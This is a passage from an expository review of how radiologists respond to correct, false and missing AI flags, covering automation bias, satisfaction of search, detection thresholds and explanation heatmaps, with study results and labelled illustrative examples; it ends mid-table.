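Psychologists studied the same problem with alarms long before radiologists had deep-learning software. In Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), students had a warning indicator to help them with a visual detection task that resembled controlling a factory process. The validity of the warnings differed between groups. The students partly adjusted their responses to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment.

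In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer proposed that people trust a warning system in two ways. Compliance is the tendency to act when the alarm goes off, and reliance is the tendency to do nothing when it does not. For someone who follows the odds, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, and reliance only on the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged cases in which the finding is absent. The negative predictive value in the worked example is 99.7%, which is less impressive than it looks because 97% of the radiographs lack the finding to begin with.

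In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked whether false alarms do more damage than misses. They found that misses lowered only reliance (trusting the system when it raises no alarm), while false alarms lowered both reliance and compliance (acting on its alarms). A system that gives too many false alarms can therefore lose its users' trust even when it raises no alarm.

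*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, describes a related experiment in which four groups flew simulated drones while searching the ground below. One group had no automatic monitor for aircraft faults. The second group's monitor was fully reliable, the third's was 60% reliable and prone to false alerts, and the fourth's was 60% reliable and prone to misses. The results were consistent with Meyer's distinction.

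The theory predicts that radiologists who use a tool with many false flags will learn to discount its correct flags too. But a radiologist is already examining the image and can check the flagged place directly, whereas a pilot busy with another task may have to act on an alarm at once. A proper test in radiology would vary the number of false flags while holding the number of misses constant, and then do the reverse.

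An experiment in Seoul came closest, although it changed both at once. For *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) asked 20 thoracic radiologists and ten residents to read 120 chest radiographs, half of them from patients with lung cancer. They then divided the readers into two groups that had performed equally well. In the second session, one group used a high-accuracy AI model and the other a low-accuracy one, and neither group knew that there were two models.

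Readers changed their original reading to follow the AI's suggestion in 67% of cases with the better model (224 of 334) and in 59% with the worse one (229 of 386). So they were somewhat more cautious with the worse model, as Meyer's students were with less valid warnings. According to RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection*, the better model raised readers' sensitivity from 53% to 63% and their specificity from 88% to 94%. The worse model did not improve either measure.

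Following the AI was sometimes right. A thoracic radiologist with 16 years of experience first judged a 71-year-old man's radiograph normal. The better model marked an area overlapping the right side of the diaphragm, with a score of 89%, and the radiologist accepted the mark. CT showed a 6.8 cm lung mass, which proved to be cancer. The 67% rate therefore includes both helpful and harmful changes, so it cannot by itself measure automation bias.

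### Experiments with false flags

The best-known demonstration of automation bias in radiology used a simulated AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings and deciding what to do next. The supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

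When the AI suggested the correct category, inexperienced radiologists chose it for 79.7% of mammograms, moderately experienced ones for 81.3% and very experienced ones for 82.3%. When the AI suggested a wrong category, they chose the correct one for 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% respectively. The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, and Dratsch said in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (RSNA, 2023) that he was surprised to find them affected too.

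These percentages cover all 12 wrong suggestions, both those that were too high, like a false flag, and those that were too low, like a miss, so they do not isolate the effect of false flags. The researchers calculated how strongly the suggestions that were too high biased readers' ratings, and the effect was largest among the least experienced. The average bias was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

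The size of the fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. The experiment compared different mammograms, and the radiologists did not read any of them without a suggestion. Some of the 12 may have been harder to classify. Only the exact category counted as correct, so a reader could also be wrong by moving one step along the scale without imagining a lesion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed this experiment among others and concluded that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

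Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) better isolated the effect of false flags in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and bleed, and time-of-flight MR angiography shows the arteries without injected dye. Nine readers examined 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial detector and once without. In ten of the scans, the detector falsely flagged at least one normal structure that resembles an aneurysm, such as a looping vessel or the slightly widened start of a small branch.

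Readers rated each segment of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table shows how often they rated the falsely flagged segments 1, which the researchers call "unremarkable", and how many follow-up MRI scans they recommended for those segments. Each group had three readers, which makes 30 ratings per group.

| Readers | Rated unremarkable, without AI | Rated unremarkable, with AI | MRI follow-ups, without AI | MRI follow-ups, with AI |
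|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 63.3% | 23.3% | 9 | 21 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 60.0% | 46.7% | 7 | 9 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 63.3% | 63.3% | 8 | 6 |

The three groups' ratings were almost the same without AI, but the false flags changed the residents' ratings far more than the other two groups', and only the residents' change was statistically significant. Most of the ratings that rose with AI had been a confident 1 without it, so the flags created new suspicions more often than they strengthened existing ones.

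The residents also gained from the software. Their sensitivity for true aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this fall could be due to chance. They found about 11 more aneurysms in 36 opportunities and recommended 12 more MRI scans for the 30 false flags.

This balance would be worse in everyday practice, where most people have no aneurysm. Kim and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 2%, with sensitivity and specificity figures from an earlier review, only about 11% of flags would be correct. That is roughly eight false flags for each correct one. If the residents kept responding as they did in the experiment, they would recommend about ten extra follow-up scans for every extra aneurysm they found. But research on alarms suggests that their responses would change, and that after weeks of mostly false flags they might start to dismiss correct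 ones.

The experiment's design also encouraged readers to accept the software's marks. They first saw five sample cases in which the software was right, and they had to look at its marks before the original images. With only three readers in each group, one unusual resident could have strongly influenced the result.

Two radiologists told the researchers that fear of legal consequences would make them recommend follow-up when the AI flagged an aneurysm, even if they doubted it was there. Another said AI findings unsettle the referring doctors, so radiologists have to justify disagreeing with the AI.

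Such a recommendation is sometimes reasonable. By the formula given earlier, following up a finding with a probability of 11% is worthwhile if missing it is more than about eight times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. But the radiologist should revise that 11% after looking at the image. When an experienced neuroradiologist recognises a harmless vessel loop, the probability falls, but the legal risk of overruling the software remains. Kim and colleagues' separate ratings are useful because researchers who record only the recommendation cannot tell this kind of caution from a mistaken reading.

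Both experiments used selected images with many wrong suggestions. A study at the Technical University of Munich, led by T. Lemke, instead used chest radiographs from 1,200 consecutive patients. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the cases once without AI and once with each of four commercial tools, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. They looked for pleural effusions, pneumothorax, nodules, masses in the central chest and infiltrates (hazy or dense areas in the lung).

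None of the tools consistently improved diagnostic accuracy. For effusions and nodules, several of the 20 combinations of radiologist and tool were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because false positives increased. Yet four of the five radiologists felt more confident with AI, and three read faster, saving a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case.

These results are closer to everyday practice than those of the other two experiments, since the tools made their own errors on an ordinary mix of patients. But the reference standard is weaker, because the researchers relied on the final clinical reports, with CT where it was available. If the original radiologist had overlooked a small effusion and the AI helped a reader see it, that would count as a false positive. This could explain part of the increase, but not why the radiologists felt more confident without becoming more accurate.

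### Correct flags that readers reject

In Toda and colleagues' experiment, doctors first marked each radiograph without AI, then revised their answers after seeing the software's marks. The software marked 117 lesions that the doctor reading the image had missed. The doctors accepted 78 of these marks (67%) and rejected the other 39. These figures do not show what share of all rejections were mistakes, because they leave out the false marks that doctors rejected.

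Readers had some reason to doubt the marks. The software also put false marks on 52 of the 140 normal radiographs, so no more than about half of its marks were correct, and readers had just judged the marked places normal. They accepted 74% of the correct marks on distinct lesions but only 55% of those on faint ones, where they most needed help.

Experience made almost no difference to how often doctors accepted correct marks. Those with less than six years of experience accepted 67%, and those with more accepted 66%. The less experienced group still benefited more from the software because they had missed more of the distinct lesions that it was good at finding.

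Readers treated older software in much the same way. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks (17%). Of the dismissed marks, 25 were on nodules of low or very low visibility. The readers accepted 16 false marks in total, so rejecting correct marks was their more common error.

Second readers made both kinds of error in a French mammography experiment. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed four radiologists the marks of a first reader, which was either another radiologist or a commercial AI tool. All the marks looked alike, and the second reader learned their source in only half of the cases. When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct the error were about twice as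 high if the first reader was the AI.

But the second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and all 13 marks came from the AI. Most were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. In six cases, the second reader did not know that the mark came from the AI, so distrust of AI cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the many false marks may have overloaded the readers, or that some boxes were too large or too small to draw attention to the cancer.

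Readers who overrule the software are often right. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examined images of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones break easily. At least five radiologists rejected each of 27 positive AI results, and 24 of those results were wrong. This shows that a shared rejection is reliable, but it doesn't show that radiologists catch most false flags, because the count leaves out those that most of the radiologists accepted.

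When the AI finds more abnormalities than the readers, as in Hong and colleagues' experiment, rejecting its output too often can be worse than accepting it. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School made a similar point about a mammography study in which AI alone outperformed readers using AI. He wrote in an editorial, quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that the readers could have had more faith in the AI.

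### Why false flags mislead some readers and not others

A 2026 experiment at the University of Nottingham seems to contradict the studies in which false flags did harm. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. On the 14 cases with false flags, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

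The readers' error rate without AI explains much of the difference. A typical reader already misjudged about four in five of these normal cases without AI, so the same appearances had misled both the readers and the software, and false flags could add few errors. In the aneurysm experiment, by contrast, readers without AI had confidently dismissed about 60% of the places that the software later flagged, so the flags could do far more harm.

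The Nottingham readers were not good at rejecting false flags either, and misjudged about 61% of the cases even with AI. Every reader did the round without AI first, so practice or familiarity with the test may have contributed to the improvement. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used the same order and also found higher specificity with AI, 85% compared with 67% without it. But sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%, as it would if readers had simply become less willing to call a mammogram suspicious.

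Visible scores may also have helped the Nottingham readers. The software marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100. On one normal mammogram, it marked two regions that scored 35 and one that scored 10. Without AI, six of the ten readers had wrongly marked a suspicious area on this mammogram, and with AI only two did. If regions with such low scores are rarely cancer, the marks should reassure the reader. In the earlier calculation, a low score can have a likelihood ratio below 1 and so reduce the odds of cancer, even though the software marks the region.

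Dratsch has proposed showing the probability of each AI output as a safeguard against automation bias. The Nottingham result is consistent with that proposal but does not test it, because no group read the same marks without scores. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, found that the form of the display changed how well radiologists detected lung nodules and masses, and that they did not necessarily perform best with the display they preferred.

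False flags also differ in how easily a reader can dismiss them. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, second readers overturned 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications, 46% of those on small ones and 21% of those on benign masses. Large calcifications often look recognisably harmless, whereas a benign mass may be hard to tell from cancer without further tests. A tool that mostly marks large calcifications may therefore waste readers' time but change few decisions, while a tool with fewer false flags could cause more recalls if they fall on masses.

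This helps explain the effect of experience. A neuroradiologist has seen many vessel loops and can recognise one when the AI wrongly flags it, but a resident may have only the AI's mark to go on. Experience would then protect readers by improving their judgement of the image, without making them more suspicious of AI in general. Toda and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since experienced and inexperienced doctors accepted correct marks equally often. In the Seoul experiment, readers' characteristics had no clear effect on how accurately they read with AI, but few of those readers were as inexperienced as the aneurysm study's residents.

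The number of false flags also matters, if the alarm experiments are a good guide. Dratsch and colleagues' readers saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one, and Kim and colleagues' readers saw five correct examples. Both groups began with more trust than readers would have in practice in a tool with a positive predictive value of 11%. The Nottingham software often placed several marks on one mammogram, so its readers may have learned to dismiss them. These explanations are tentative because the studies differ in their images, readers, software and displays.

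A tool that checks for many findings can be much more accurate for some than for others, so no single level of trust suits all its flags. In the Ankara study, the second vendor's tool had a positive predictive value of 4% for pneumothorax, although well over half of its flags overall were correct. A radiologist who trusted all its flags equally would give too much weight to a pneumothorax flag and too little to many of the others. A radiologist who discounted all its flags because of the false pneumothorax ones would also discount correct flags for other findings. A department can reduce this risk by measuring the tool's positive predictive value for each finding on its own images and telling its radiologists the results.

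## What readers miss when the AI is silent or marks only some findings

Knowing how often each flag is correct helps a radiologist judge the flags, but not the unflagged parts of the image. The invented 72-year-old man, for example, has consolidation and a small nodule. If the software flags neither, a busy radiologist may glance at the image and sign a normal report. If it flags only the consolidation, the radiologist may report pneumonia and overlook the nodule.

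A radiologist who searches less because the software has flagged nothing is showing what Meyer called reliance. A radiologist may also find a consolidation and then overlook a nodule, an error called satisfaction of search that also happens without AI. Software that marks only the consolidation may make this error more likely by drawing attention away from the nodule.

It is reasonable for readers to rely to some extent on the absence of a flag. In the earlier example with a prevalence of 3%, the absence of a flag lowers the probability that a suspicious-looking finding is real from 33% to 5%. A reader who follows these odds will dismiss a few real findings along with many more false ones. Lower sensitivity on findings that the AI missed therefore does not by itself prove bias. The size of the loss and whether readers gain more elsewhere also matter.

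### Cancers that the software did not mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of the ten readers in the Nottingham mammography experiment, first without AI and later with it. The readers worked in the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Of the 60 cases, 40 were cancers and 20 were normal. Lunit's software had marked 26 of the cancers and missed 14, and it had placed false marks on 14 of the normal cases.

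On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of the 14 alone and five or six with AI. Specificity on the falsely marked cases rose from 21% to 39%, a smaller change.

The eye-tracking results changed much less. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the falsely marked cases, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images. Taib and colleagues interpret the results as reduced search effort in the missed cancers and a more superficial review of the false marks.

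Reduced searching probably explains only part of the loss. The fixation rate fell by about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Readers may have looked at many of these cancers and decided that the unmarked shadows were harmless. A fixation rate for the whole mammogram cannot show whether this happened, because it does not measure how long readers looked at the cancer itself.

Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no visible marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, AuntMinnie reports. Cases with many marks may also contain more to examine, so the marks may not have caused all of the nine-second difference.

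The experiment's main weakness is that every reader used AI in the second round. Practice should have helped them find more cancers, so it probably doesn't explain the fall in sensitivity. But readers may have become less willing to call a mammogram suspicious, as may have happened in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment. A group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from repetition.

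The choice of cases also matters. The software had missed 35% of the cancers and left 30% of the normal cases unmarked, so readers could infer almost nothing about cancer from the absence of a mark. Those who expected a commercial product to perform better would have relied too much on that absence. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested one manufacturer's software, included few correctly unmarked cases and recruited readers with little experience of AI.

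### Earlier evidence from mammography and search experiments

Researchers found similar losses with software that predates deep learning. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers saw 60 cases with computer marks, and 19 other readers saw the same cases without them. Half of the cases had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had got wrong. Readers with the marks had lower sensitivity, and the difference was greatest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. Each reader saw the cases only once, so repetition cannot explain the result, but differences between the two groups of readers might.

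An average can hide such losses. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed an experiment in which 50 readers had interpreted 180 mammograms with and without CAD. The original analysis had found no significant average effect. The reanalysis found that CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points on 45 relatively easy cancers, most of which the software had detected. For the six most discriminating readers, CAD lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points (confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7) on 15 difficult cancers. The analysis was exploratory and this interval is wide, but the result suggests that CAD can harm the best readers' performance most when a cancer is hard to see.

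*When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which people with no medical training looked for targets in patterned noise. A simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. When the marks showed where a target might be, people performed better overall but missed more of the unmarked targets than people without CAD did. They also examined less of the search area. When the marks helped people identify a target rather than locate it, they neither clearly improved nor clearly worsened performance.

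In such experiments, often half of the images contain a target, whereas fewer than one in 100 women screened has breast cancer. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, compared high and low prevalence in an artificial task modelled on mammography. The drop in detection of targets that CAD left unmarked was greater when targets were rare. An interactive version of CAD did not cause this drop. Two-thirds of the Nottingham cases had cancer, so the harm from each cancer that the AI misses could be greater in actual screening. But a search for rare targets in patterned noise is a weak basis for predicting what an experienced radiologist will do.

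AI narrowed radiologists' visual search in one study and widened it in another. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists reading mammograms with AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. The 12 radiologists read 150 cases, half of them with cancer, according to Technology Networks' *AI support improves accuracy in breast cancer screening*. On chest radiographs, Matsumoto and colleagues found that readers reached lesions sooner with the AI's boxes but spent longer on the image and covered more of the lungs. That study had only three readers, too few to show whether the type of image, the display or the individual readers caused the difference between the two results.

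### When gains outweigh losses

A tool that makes readers miss more unmarked cancers can still help them find more cancers in total. Let s be the share of cancers that the software marks, g the gain in readers' sensitivity on those cancers and l the loss on unmarked ones. Total sensitivity rises if

s × g > (1 − s) × l.

If the software marks 80% of cancers, readers need to gain more than 8 percentage points on the marked ones to outweigh the Nottingham loss of 32 points. If it marks 90%, a gain of about 3.6 points is enough. If it marks 65%, as in the Nottingham test set, they need more than 17 points. The loss may change with the software's accuracy, because readers have more reason to rely on a better tool.

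The largest practical test of this balance is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, are a useful measure because readers missed some of them at screening. Their rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

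These results make it unlikely that AI greatly increased missed cancers in that programme, but they do not show what happens when readers see the marks from the start. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that MASAI's readers examined each mammogram before seeing the marks. Two radiologists also read every case in the highest of the software's ten risk categories. The trial therefore tested a whole workflow, including safeguards that the Nottingham experiment lacked.

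### A study in which readers recorded only flagged lesions

Capsule endoscopy demands sustained attention from the reader because the small camera the patient swallows records around 50,000 images over about eight hours. Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, tested an open-source detector called SEE-AI on 249 examinations from six Japanese hospitals. Two experienced endoscopists each read about half of the videos with the software's boxes and the other half without. A third endoscopist settled disagreements.

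The readers found 1,532 of 1,550 lesions (98.8%) with AI and 1,339 (86.4%) without it. Mean reading time fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes. But with AI, they recorded only lesions that the software had marked with a box.

The readers could have found lesions the software missed, because they reviewed the entire video and not just the flagged frames. But the software may have left very little to find. Its threshold was only 0.1, and it drew an average of 1,470 boxes per video, 63% of them on places without a confirmed lesion. Or the readers may have paid little attention to unmarked areas. Miyazono and colleagues think the boxes saved time by helping readers focus on suspicious places.

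The endoscopist reading without AI found all 18 lesions that the one reading with AI missed. Most or all of the 18 may have been unmarked, but the researchers do not say whether the reader with AI rejected a box on any of them. That reader found no unmarked lesions that the other missed. If both had searched the unmarked frames equally well, each should have found some, which suggests that the reader with AI searched them less well. Bubbles, debris or a partial view obscured many of the 18, which could have affected both the software and the reader.

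The total excludes lesions that neither endoscopist found, so the true sensitivities are probably lower. The study also had only two readers, both experienced. In some earlier capsule studies, AI-assisted reading took less than six minutes, often because readers reviewed only the segments that the software had flagged. Readers who work this way cannot find lesions in unflagged segments.

### Missing a second finding after finding the first

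Radiologists proposed in the 1960s that finding one abnormality could make a reader miss another. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, tested the idea with pairs of chest radiographs that were identical except for a simulated nodule added to one of them. They compared how accurately readers detected the abnormalities that were already there. A difference in accuracy therefore could not come from one patient being harder to diagnose than another.

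Adding the nodule made readers less accurate at detecting the original abnormalities. The 1990 paper calls the effect substantial, but in a later version of the experiment the area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.68 without the nodule to 0.65 with it. An effect that small would rarely change whether a reader finds a particular abnormality, but it could add up over thousands of images.

Counting misses without matched images can exaggerate the effect. People tend to find the easier of two targets first, so the remaining target tends to be harder than average even if finding the first had no influence on the search for it. In *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) compared four ways of analysing the same laboratory data and got estimates of the effect ranging from 0.93 to 1.63 standard deviations.

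Researchers first thought that readers missed further abnormalities because finding one satisfied them and they stopped searching too soon. *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (1991) tested this by timing ten observers before and after they found an abnormality. According to Adamo and colleagues, readers spent about as long on images with several abnormalities as on images with one. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998), researchers recorded the gaze of 20 radiologists as they read ten radiographs with and without an added nodule. The radiologists looked at the original abnormalities for a similar time in both versions, so they had usually looked at the ones they failed to report.

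Stopping early may still matter in other tasks. *Satisfaction of search*, a 2026 experiment designed to resemble medical image reading, found that people who missed a second target had tended to stop searching early. Adamo and colleagues also describe more misses among people who searched for less time after finding the first target.

Another explanation is that one finding makes the reader look for more of the same. In simulated baggage searches, people missed a second target less often when it was identical to the first, though they still sometimes missed it. By this account, a radiologist who has just found consolidation would be better prepared to notice another hazy area than a small round nodule.

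The first finding may also take up attention and working memory. In laboratory searches, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the screen once they had found it. Hiding the AI's box after the radiologist accepts it might therefore help, but this needs testing on medical images.

Thinking aloud also seems to help. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues had 20 observers describe what they were examining on 58 radiographs. Adamo and colleagues report that this reduced misses, and that most of the remaining misses appeared to be failures to recognise an abnormality. None of the three explanations accounts for all the results. Samulski, Snoeren and colleagues (2011) point out in *Computer-aided detection as a decision assistant in chest radiography* that longer searches seldom reveal new abnormalities,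 so telling readers to search for longer may not help much.

The effect has also changed over time. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 radiologists and 64 digital radiographs (*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*). Adding a nodule no longer reduced accuracy in detecting the other abnormalities (p = 0.93), and radiologists spent about as long on the images. But they became more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (p < 0.001).

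This reluctance reduces both correct and false reports, so the ROC area can stay the same, but that doesn't help a patient whose radiologist leaves out a real fracture. When the researchers reanalysed the early experiments, they found the same reluctance alongside the loss of accuracy. They don't know why the loss of accuracy disappeared, but suggest that changes in training and practice may be responsible.

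### An unmarked finding beside a correctly marked one

Anything that makes one part of an image stand out could contribute to this kind of miss. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen*, note that radiologists report abnormalities outside the bowel less often when a contrast agent highlights the bowel. A correct AI mark on a chest radiograph might likewise make readers less likely to report abnormalities elsewhere in the image. But it might also save effort that they could use to search the rest of the image.

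Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues tested this with simulated software in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (2007). Sixteen observers read 57 chest radiographs, half of which showed real abnormalities, with and without an added nodule. A white dot on a printed copy of the radiograph marked each added nodule, and the software never made a false mark. Observers had to accept or reject the dot before describing other abnormalities.

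The dots helped observers report more nodules than in the original experiment (49 compared with 43), but they did not prevent satisfaction of search. Even with the dots, the area under the ROC curve for the other abnormalities fell from 0.68 to 0.65. This fall did not differ significantly from the one in the earlier work without marks (p = 0.52), so the experiment shows no clear additional harm from the marks. Observers seemed somewhat more reluctant to report other abnormalities, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.052).

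No published experiment appears to have measured how often readers using current AI miss an unflagged finding when another is correctly flagged. The comparison between marked and unmarked nodules relied on separate experiments, and the marks were perfect and covered one kind of finding, unlike the output of a current chest tool. The Nottingham experiment measured the effect of missing marks, but it did not compare the same cancer with and without a correct mark elsewhere on the mammogram.

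Researchers could extend the original method by taking radiographs that show a rib fracture and adding a simulated nodule to a copy of each. Readers would see both versions with and without AI, and the AI would flag the nodule but never the fracture. The invented results below show how to separate the effects.

| Share of fractures reported | Without AI | With AI, fracture not flagged |
|---|---|---|
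| Fracture alone | 70% | 60% (no flags) |
| Fracture and nodule | 65% | 45% (nodule flagged) |

Here, ordinary satisfaction of search lowers detection of the fracture by 5 percentage points, from 70% to 65%. The AI's silence lowers it by 10 points when the fracture is alone. When the nodule is present and flagged, using the AI lowers it by 20 points, 10 more than when the fracture is alone. A further version, in which the AI flags neither finding on radiographs with both, would show whether the correct flag caused the additional 10 points.

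Half of the readers should use AI in the first session and the other half in the second, with several weeks between sessions. The set also needs radiographs without fractures, so that researchers can tell whether readers are worse at detecting fractures or more reluctant to report them. The AI's output should be mostly correct on the other images, or readers will learn to distrust it during the test.

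Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 350 readings for each cell of the table, for example from 20 readers each assessing 18 fractures. Detecting a 10-point difference between two such falls would take about twice as many. Both numbers are minimums, because readings of the same image or by the same person are not independent. Simulation makes it easier to produce enough matched images. Adamo, Roque and colleagues inserted up to two masses or calcifications into computer models of the breast for *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (2023).

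### Fewer AI misses or fewer flags

A hospital can lower the AI's thresholds so that it misses fewer findings, but the AI will then add more marks. Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers prioritize reducing misses, since readers may dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding marks, because reading times were longer when there were more of them. Changing the threshold alone cannot achieve both aims, which would require software that distinguishes cancers from normal tissue more accurately.

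There may also be little room to lower the threshold. The Nottingham software's threshold was already 10 out of 100, and the 14 missed cancers still had no correct mark.

The AI in the capsule study had a low threshold and drew hundreds of false boxes per video, but readers were still faster with it and made few false reports. They could compare neighbouring frames to rule out a bubble or a piece of debris. False marks on aneurysm scans are harder to dismiss, and the residents in Kim and colleagues' experiment recommended more follow-up scans because of them. A low threshold therefore suits types of finding for which the department's least experienced readers can confidently rule out false marks on the image.

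Lowering the threshold can also affect how carefully people search. If the AI missed 20% of findings and readers overlooked 61% of those, as the median reader did in Nottingham, about 12% of all findings would go unreported. Halving the AI's misses would cut this to 6% if readers behaved the same way. But if they came to trust the improved tool and overlooked 90% of the findings it missed, the figure would be 9%.

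False flags could have the opposite effect. Dixon and colleagues found that frequent false alarms also reduce reliance, and radiologists who lose confidence in a tool may search more carefully themselves. To choose a threshold, a department therefore needs to measure what its readers report at each setting as well as what the software detects.

### Findings the tool was never built to detect

An AI tool cannot flag a finding that is not on its list, whatever the threshold. It may leave a radiograph unflagged because it checked for a pneumothorax and found none, or because it cannot report the tumour that is present. The two cases look the same on the screen if the display shows only flags.

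*Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* shows how much software can leave out when it detects only one type of finding. The researchers ran nodule software on 5,722 chest radiographs from British patients. Of the radiologists' reports, 3% described an abnormality that might be cancer, and only 59% of these described a nodule. The others described masses (larger than nodules) or signs such as thickened pleura and loss of lung volume, which the developers had not trained the software to find.

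The software detected 54.5% of the suspicious nodules, so it marked a suspicious nodule in about a third of the patients whose reports raised the possibility of cancer, counting only what it was trained to find. It may have marked some of the masses by chance, but a radiologist could not rely on that. The sensitivity for nodules does not show this gap because it was calculated after excluding the other abnormalities.

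Longer lists narrow the gap but do not close it. The Singapore tool's list still omits catheters and bone lesions. A tool may also flag one effect of a disease but have no category for the disease itself. For example, it could correctly flag a pleural effusion caused by a tumour that is not on its list. The radiologist would then have a real finding to report and no prompt to look for its cause. Satisfaction of search is most likely in this situation.

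When the software flags nothing, a reader's opinion about a finding it does not check for should not change. The likelihood ratio in the earlier odds calculation is 1, because the software is equally likely to flag nothing whether that finding is present or absent. The display should therefore list the findings the software checked for, and should not use the word "normal" when it means only that none of them reached the threshold.

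Before buying a tool, a department can estimate how many important findings the tool is not designed to detect. It can take 1,000 of its own recent reports, list every abnormality that led to treatment or further tests, and count how many are not on the manufacturer's list of detectable findings. Radiologists then know which findings they must always look for themselves, whatever the software has flagged.

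## Whether explanations help readers reject wrong AI output

Readers in the experiments described so far accepted some false flags and dismissed some correct ones. An explanation is supposed to prevent both errors, because a radiologist who sees why the AI flagged a nodule should be able to judge whether the reason is good. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians and medical students in which 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis.

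A fair test shows readers the same wrong output with and without the explanation. It should also use the AI's own errors, because the heatmap a network produces for a real mistake may differ from one that researchers attach to an invented mistake. Few experiments meet both conditions. Tests without readers are not encouraging, since Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps hardly separated wrong flags from correct ones, but a radiologist might notice things in a map that an automatic measure misses.

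### Altered advice on mammograms

The largest reported benefit comes from an experiment that Filippo Pesapane led at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with an AI-suggested category on a scale like BI-RADS, and finally with a Grad-CAM heatmap as well. In 30% of cases, the researchers had moved the suggestion up or down by one category without telling the readers.

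The readers saw some of the altered suggestions before making their own decision and others only after a first rating.

| | Category only | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
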